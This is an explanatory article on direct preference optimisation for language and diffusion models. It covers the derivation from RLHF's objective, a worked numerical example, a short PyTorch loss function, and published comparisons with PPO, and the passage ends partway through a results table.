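# Direct preference optimisation for language models and diffusion models

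## What problem does direct preference optimisation address?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI had used to make its GPT-3 language model follow instructions. Both methods use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two outputs, one of which a person preferred. RLHF needs a complicated process to train a model from those pairs, and DPO was an attempt to avoid most of that complexity.

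### Why developers train on comparisons

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the model learns the text's errors and bad habits along with everything else. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know that the misconception exists without repeating it in half of its answers, which is roughly what faithful imitation of the population would produce.

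The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers. The model can only be as good as those examples. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found limits to this approach. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce every example, including careless ones, and the examples here were summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts.

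Someone who could not write a decent summary of a court ruling may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

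A pair also contains a worse answer, which a demonstration lacks. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much this helps. It started with a summarisation model whose output beat the human-written references 45% of the time. Training the model further to imitate only the preferred summaries from a set of 64,000 comparisons raised that figure to 52%. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one raised it to 83%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the ranking model used to score the summaries was trained on those same comparisons and was also used to choose the best training checkpoint. The higher-scoring model's summaries were also longer, averaging 41 words against 31.

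Training on human preferences can also introduce faults. The summarisation model of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries by a wide margin. The team suspected that labellers were using copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. DPO, like RLHF, trains on such labels as given.

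### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic pipeline. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT through supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning.

For the supervised stage, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. All further training updates one copy of the resulting model, called the policy (a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt). Another copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

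Then comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, higher for outputs that people tend to prefer. To train it, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine outputs give 36 of them). The labels are choices and the network produces numbers, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model:

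$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs for the same prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Their rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, where $r_1$ is short for $r(x,y_1)$, the number that the reward model returns for $x$ and $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the first output should win about 73 comparisons in 100. With a difference of 3, it should win about 95. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1 because the probability depends only on the difference, a property that the derivation of DPO relies on.

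Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, φ, to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In the example above, the pair adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss if the labeller chose the answer with the higher reward, and about 1.31 otherwise.

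InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with each other (about 73%).

In the last stage there are no human labels at all. The policy writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the scores go up. The formal goal is expected reward minus β times KL divergence:

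$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the outputs that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, where θ denotes its parameters. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can be estimated by sampling outputs from the policy, dividing the policy's probability of each by the reference model's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β determines how heavily the penalty is weighted. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as probable under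 the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward.

Developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, because a text is a series of discrete token choices and gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in classic RLHF, instead samples answers and compares each score with a prediction from another network, the value network, which estimates from a partial text how well the whole will score. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored above the prediction and lowers it for tokens in answers that scored below. It also clips its updates, which removes any training benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion, often 20%, in one round.

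The KL penalty holds the policy back because the reward model reliably measures what people like only for text that resembles its training data. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated the resulting problem, called overoptimisation, by training a series of policies against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths and having people judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, human approval fell short of the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it a policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In some of the tasks that Ziegler and colleagues studied, labellers judged only whether a passage sounded, for instance, positive and happy, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text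 coherent and on topic.

### What the pipeline costs

RLHF took considerable effort, but it worked well enough to justify it. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

PPO in this form uses four networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size, which according to Zhao and colleagues takes four times as much memory for model weights as plain fine-tuning. A smaller reward model lowers this multiple. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their largest policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

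Sampling takes time as well. A language model generates text one token at a time, and because PPO changes the policy after every batch, the next batch of answers has to wait for the update. Stiennon and colleagues sampled about a million summaries this way, 512 at a time. Reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

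PPO also has more settings to tune than DPO. For a Reddit summarisation experiment, *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a competing algorithm, lists five for PPO beyond the usual batch size, learning rate and training length: a discount factor, a smoothing parameter for the value estimates, the clip ratio, the weight of the value network's loss and the KL coefficient, β. For DPO it lists only β. These counts don't show how sensitive training is to each setting, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target. Zhao and colleagues considered a correct PPO implementation difficult enough that they compared their own method with summaries from OpenAI's existing model instead of re-implementing the algorithm. They were promoting a rival method, but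 Lambert gives a similar account in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF: in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open replications of the pipeline, and most models called "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning.

### Diffusion models

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise at various strengths to real images and have a network predict the noise they added. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many small steps, guided by the text prompt. Imitation has the same weakness here as in text, because the network learns from whatever pictures the dataset contains, good or bad. People can also compare two pictures for the same prompt as easily as two paragraphs. A language model's probability for any text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but there is no comparably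 easy way to calculate a diffusion model's probability for a finished picture, so researchers had to adapt DPO before applying it to diffusion models.

### Where DPO came in

Google's SLiC-HF, which also dates from May 2023, skipped reinforcement learning before DPO did. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, counts it as technically the first modern direct alignment algorithm, meaning a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF's loss penalises the policy whenever the log-probability of the preferred output fails to exceed that of the rejected one by a set margin. A second term keeps the policy from drifting by training it to imitate good examples.

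Human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%, but the SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and most of the advantage disappeared once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. This version also needed a separate ranking model, with 11 billion parameters, to sort summaries sampled from the fine-tuned model into better and worse. The version that trained directly on the human comparisons was as simple as fine-tuning, but its summaries kept getting longer without settling at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the loss because it was simple and naturally suited to pairwise data.

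Rafailov and colleagues started with RLHF's KL-penalised objective and derived from it a classification-style loss on preference pairs. If the derivation holds, a developer can aim for the same optimum as RLHF without running reinforcement learning.

DPO was meant to remove most of the apparatus above. Of the four networks, it drops the separate reward model and the value network, and keeps only the policy and the frozen reference model. The policy generates nothing during training, so there is no waiting for samples. Lambert points out that a developer can also run the reference model over the dataset once, store its probabilities and then drop it from memory. Rafailov and colleagues also promised that DPO would not need significant tuning of settings, but by Lambert's account people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, which included surprisingly low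 learning rates.

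## How does it learn from preference pairs without a reward model?

In RLHF, reinforcement learning searches for the policy that best balances high reward against low drift from the reference model. DPO uses a formula that gives this optimal policy for any reward function. Rearranged, the formula takes a policy and the reference model and gives a reward function for which that policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the policy as if it were the reward model (hence their paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*), adjusting its probabilities until the rewards they imply fit the labellers' choices.

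### Step 1: find the optimal policy for a given reward

Take any reward function $r(x,y)$ and hold it fixed. The KL penalty in RLHF's objective is an average over the policy's outputs, just as the expected reward is, so both fit inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, everything then fits under a single logarithm:

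$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not add up to 1 over all possible outputs, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum solves that. The sum has a name, the partition function:

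$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Write $\pi^*$ for the denominator after this division. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big] - \log Z(x)\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward function and the reference model, but not on the policy, so a change of policy affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

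$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work on reinforcement learning, some of it from 2007.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β is 1:

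| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The fourth column adds up to 3.78, which is Z, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. B has the highest reward and becomes the most likely answer, but A keeps more than a third of the probability because the reference model favoured it. A policy that always answered B would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.3), or 1.20, for a net of 0.80. The unchanged reference model does better, with a reward of 1.10 and no penalty, and the optimal policy does best, with a net of 1.33.

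### Step 2: write the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging it gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with the ratio is the implicit reward. It is positive for outputs that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative for outputs that are less probable.

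In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33 (calculated from the unrounded probabilities). Each is 1.33 below the reward in the table, because Z is 3.78 and log 3.78 is 1.33. Someone who had only the two columns of probabilities could not recover the original rewards of 1, 2 and 0, because they would not know Z. They could still work out that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than C's.

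Output A lost probability despite its positive reward because an output becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds the offset, β log Z(x). Here the offset is 1.33 and A's reward is 1.

### Step 3: put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

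$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. In the example, B should win about 73% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, and both figures can be calculated without Z or the original rewards.

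Z also cancels when labellers rank several outputs instead of choosing between two. Rafailov and colleagues derive a second version of the loss for that case from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Lambert says developers use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

### Step 4: fit the policy to the labels

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, because nobody has the reward function behind the labellers' choices. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters θ that make the observed choices as probable as possible. That means minimising the negative log-likelihood, with $\hat r_\theta$ standing for the trainable policy's implicit reward:

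$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the DPO loss is very close to the loss for training a reward model in RLHF. In DPO, the implicit reward replaces the reward model's score, so training updates the policy's parameters instead of a reward model's.

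The loss is also easy to differentiate, unlike RLHF's objective, because $y_w$ and $y_l$ are fixed texts from a dataset and training involves no sampling. The policy only has to compute the probability of each text, as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Why nobody can calculate Z

If Z were easy to calculate, a developer with a reward function could compute the target for each output directly and would not need pairs. But Z is a sum over every possible output, and *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) notes that there are infinitely many. Limiting the length barely helps, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>470</sup> texts of exactly 100 tokens.

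Z is a sum too long to compute, but it is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. In principle, one could estimate it by generating some answers, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) explains why this fails. With β at 0.1, every reward is multiplied by ten before it is exponentiated, so a few very rare and very good answers make up nearly all of the average. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the answers that matter most lie about ten standard deviations above the mean, and a reasonable estimate takes about 10<sup>40</sup> samples. Real rewards are not exactly normal, but those in the paper's experiments did have a tail of unusually high values.

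Their method makes Z computable by replacing each output's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original rewards are continuous, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the rewards, so Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1). The method can then train on single outputs by regression, but it needs a numerical score for each one, from a reward model or something like a suite of software tests. A preference pair contains no such score, so DPO still needs Z to cancel.

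### Why reward differences are enough

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no information that matters for the policy when Z drops out.

Two reward functions are called equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt gives an equivalent function. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so preference data can't show which of them is the true reward function. The choice between them doesn't affect the optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the numerator and $Z$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels.

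That leaves the possibility that some reward functions cannot be written as a log-ratio at all, in which case DPO would be unable to learn certain preferences. Theorem 1 of the paper rules this out. If β is positive and the reference model gives every output a probability above zero, every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

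The proof is to subtract β log Z(x) from any reward function in the class. The new reward function is still in the class because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. By step 2, the new reward function equals the log-ratio for the optimal policy.

Each class has only one such member. If two policies, π and π′, gave equivalent log-ratio rewards, π′ would equal π multiplied by the same factor, $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, for every output. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and the policies are the same. This member is the reward function whose partition function equals 1. In the three-answer example, it assigns −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. A language model's output probabilities always add up to 1, so DPO arrives at this member without an extra constraint.

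Implicit rewards are comparable only between outputs for the same prompt. An answer with an implicit reward of 0.5 is not necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 0.2, because the offset β log Z(x) may differ between the two prompts.

Reinforcement learning may need to correct for the same offset, but DPO does not. The offset does not change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning either, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that leaving it in can make the gradient estimates very noisy and training unstable. PPO's value network can compensate for the offset but can be hard to train. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the offset from one sample.

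### One training pair

The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This number is tiny, so developers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A log-probability of −42 is normal for a short answer. For a 30-token answer, it means the model gave each token a probability of about 0.25 on average.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, some way into training, one pair looks like this:

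| | Preferred output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −55 |
| Change | +2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.7. The loss for this pair is −log σ(0.7), which is 0.40.

At the start of training the policy was identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards were zero, the margin was zero and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.69. Every pair starts at this loss, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. Here the reference model already gave the preferred output about 3,000 times the probability of the rejected one, but that didn't lower the starting loss, because the loss depends only on how much the policy has changed that ratio since training began.

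### What the gradient does

Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

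The formula follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(u), where u is the margin, is −σ(−u), which gives the weight. The derivative of the margin is β times the bracket on the right. The reference model's log-probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ.

Inside that bracket, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is the direction that makes the preferred output more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on that output would move the parameters the same way. The term for $y_l$ has a minus sign, so it lowers the rejected output's probability.

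The weight scales each pair's effect on the policy update. It equals the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the labeller would have chosen the rejected output. In the example, it started at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.33 at a margin of 0.7. At a margin of 3 it would be below 0.05. At a margin of −3, where the implicit rewards order the pair wrongly, it is about 0.95, so training concentrates on such pairs.

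The weight also lets yes-or-no labels produce graded rewards. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B from the three-answer example. B's true reward is 1 higher, so about 73 people choose B and 27 choose A. When the implicit rewards also differ by 1, each label for B has a weight of 0.27 and each label for A has a weight of 0.73. The total push towards B is 73 × 0.27 and the total push towards A is 27 × 0.73, so the two cancel and training settles at the correct difference of 1.

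Rafailov and colleagues tried leaving out the weight, which gives an existing method called unlikelihood training. It raises the log-probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of rejected ones. They included it in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, where they also tried lowering the probability of rejected outputs less strongly. They dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because it produced mostly meaningless text. The two sample summaries they print consist almost entirely of the word "when", repeated until the output ends.

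The DPO paper attributes the failure of the unweighted loss to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the unweighted loss keeps improving as the rejected output's log-probability falls from −55 to −550, and these updates change parameters that the model also uses for every other output. In DPO, the weight would be practically zero long before that point. The experiment does not show which property of the weight matters most. Removing the weight removes both the focus on wrongly ordered pairs and all influence of the reference model during training, because the reference model affects DPO's gradient only through the weight, apart from supplying the starting point.

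### DPO in code

The loss takes a few lines of Python with the PyTorch library:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy_w, policy_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    # Each input holds one log-probability per pair,
    # summed over the tokens of the output (not the prompt).
    reward_w = beta * (policy_w - ref_w)  # preferred output
    reward_l = beta * (policy_l - ref_l)  # rejected output
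    return -F.logsigmoid(reward_w - reward_l).mean()
```

The function returns 0.40 for the inputs −40, −55, −42 and −50. Lambert's version also records the two implicit rewards separately, so a developer can watch them during training.

The last two inputs, the reference model's log-probabilities, never change, so they can be cached before training as two numbers per pair (−42 and −50 in the example). Lambert says that this halves peak memory compared with keeping both models loaded. The saving is probably smaller when training updates all of the policy's parameters, because the gradients and optimiser state, which only the policy needs, then take up a lot of memory too.

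Before training, the developer needs a preference dataset and a reference model that match. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the supervised fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the same model then serves as both the reference model and the starting point for training. Developers often want to reuse a public dataset whose answers came from a different model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the dataset's preferred answers and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch. They did this in their dialogue experiment, fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model, on preferred answers from an unknown model.

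The original DPO experiments used a default β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarisation, β was raised to 0.5. When Matrenok and colleagues tuned DPO in 2025 to compare it with their own method, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they searched at or below the original defaults, with β between 0.01 and 0.1 and learning rates between one ten-millionth and one millionth.

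### What β does

In the formula for the optimal policy, a larger β keeps the probabilities closer to the reference model's. In the three-answer example, β = 1 gave B a probability of 0.59. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, hardly different from the reference model's. With β = 0.1, B's probability is more than 99.99%.

β scales the log-ratios in DPO's loss, which contains no explicit penalty. Suppose again that labellers choose B over A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. To match that difference, the policy has to make B about 7 times as likely relative to A as it was under the reference model when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A lower β therefore makes the policy move further from the reference model to fit the same labels.

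For the training pair above, a β of 0.5 would have given a margin of 3.5 with the same log-probabilities, and both the loss and the weight would have been about 0.03. The pair would have almost stopped influencing training, whereas at a β of 0.1 its weight was 0.33.

DPO never measures the KL divergence that β is supposed to control, since that would require sampling from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. PPO applies a KL penalty to every answer the policy generates, and a developer can change β during a run if the policy is drifting too fast. Lambert calls DPO's KL distance static, because the dataset and the chosen β determine the solution that training heads towards. How close a run gets to that solution also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

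### What the derivation assumes

Theorem 1's two conditions are easy to meet, because the developer chooses a positive β and a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. The claim that minimising the DPO loss leads to RLHF's optimal policy also depends on three larger assumptions.

- **Bradley–Terry labels.** Step 3 assumes that labellers choose as if each output had a single reward and the difference between two rewards fixed the odds. Amini and colleagues call this a strong assumption. RLHF makes it too when it trains a reward model in the usual way.
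- **A policy that can express the optimum.** Step 1 finds the best policy among all possible probability distributions, whereas a real policy is a network of limited size. Training also has to find the right parameters. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes that real models often miss the optimum on both counts.
- **Data that covers the relevant outputs.** The loss compares only outputs that appear in the dataset, while the optimal policy assigns a probability to every output.

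The three-answer example shows why coverage is needed. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A with B and none involving C. The loss is then lowest whenever B is about 1.63 times as likely as A. The optimal policy satisfies this with probabilities of 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, which usually gives the worst answer, C. Comparisons of C with A or B would remove this ambiguity. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how training on one pair can make both of its outputs less likely and an unseen third output more likely.

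## Does it perform as well as reinforcement learning?

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but experiments have given different answers about whether they produce equally good models. The paper that introduced DPO reported that it matched or beat PPO. In comparisons from 2024, PPO did better, usually by a little but by a lot on competitive programming. By 2025 there was evidence that DPO does about as well as a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, provided that the model keeps writing new answers for its own training pairs. Most of the gap seems to be due to the source and age of the training answers, and less of it to DPO's loss.

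### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI language model, to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier replaced human judges, both labelling the training pairs and scoring the results. Because the team therefore knew the true reward function, which researchers normally don't, they could plot the reward each model earned against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, which covered several methods and penalty strengths, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores and so avoided the errors of a learned reward model.

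That last result mainly shows that PPO was not reaching the optimum of its own objective. For any given KL divergence there is a highest achievable reward, and PPO finished below DPO even with access to the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues had already improved on an off-the-shelf PPO implementation by normalising the rewards and tuning the settings further. Their experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective well, but it does not show how a better PPO run would have done.

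In the second test, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time.

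DPO's four-point lead is smaller than the effect of the judge's instructions. DPO won 47% of its direct comparisons with PPO when Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. They used the second prompt for their main results because the first favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people liked. Human judgements support that choice, but the GPT-4 results alone could favour either method, depending on the prompt.

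The team then tested both summarisation models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%. PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, so one might have expected it to transfer better.

Rafailov and colleagues did not really compare DPO with PPO on dialogue. They tried a publicly available PPO model from a well-known source, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B. They instead used best-of-128, which samples 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better. They called best-of-128 a rough proxy for PPO, and it is rough because it selects among a model's answers without changing the model.

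None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters. A larger concern is that the PPO baseline may have been weak. A public PPO model failed to improve on its own base model, which suggests that PPO is easy to run badly, and outperforming a badly run baseline is little evidence that DPO performs as well as PPO run well.

### PPO with better settings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did poorly on academic benchmarks when the companies behind successful chatbots relied on it. On programming tasks, much of the answer lay in the settings. They started with a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama that solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in a benchmark called APPS, given five attempts at each. PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0%, less than half. Three changes reversed the damage:

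| Training | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

An advantage is the difference between an answer's score and the value network's prediction, and normalising puts these differences on a common scale. The last change slowly updates the reference model towards the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point for the whole run.

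PPO outperformed DPO in dialogue even without the three changes to its settings. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and scored the results with a separate reward model. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532 and DPO scored 0.611, while PPO scored 0.718 with the changes and 0.706 without them. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% and DPO 30%, with the rest tied.

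The most lopsided result came from CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero, with the model writing meaningless fragments of code.

PPO and DPO were trained on different material, which makes this comparison less even than it looks. The PPO model generated its own programs and received a reward when they passed the tests, while the DPO model learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. The DPO model's pass rate also fell from 15% to exactly zero, which looks more like a collapsed training run than a measure of what DPO can do with code.

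In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more fairly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released model, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. DPO trained the model directly on the pairs. PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and took its prompts from the same dataset. They then tested every model on 11 benchmarks.

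PPO came out ahead on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. The difference is statistically significant, and it is small. The breakdown by skill is more informative:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
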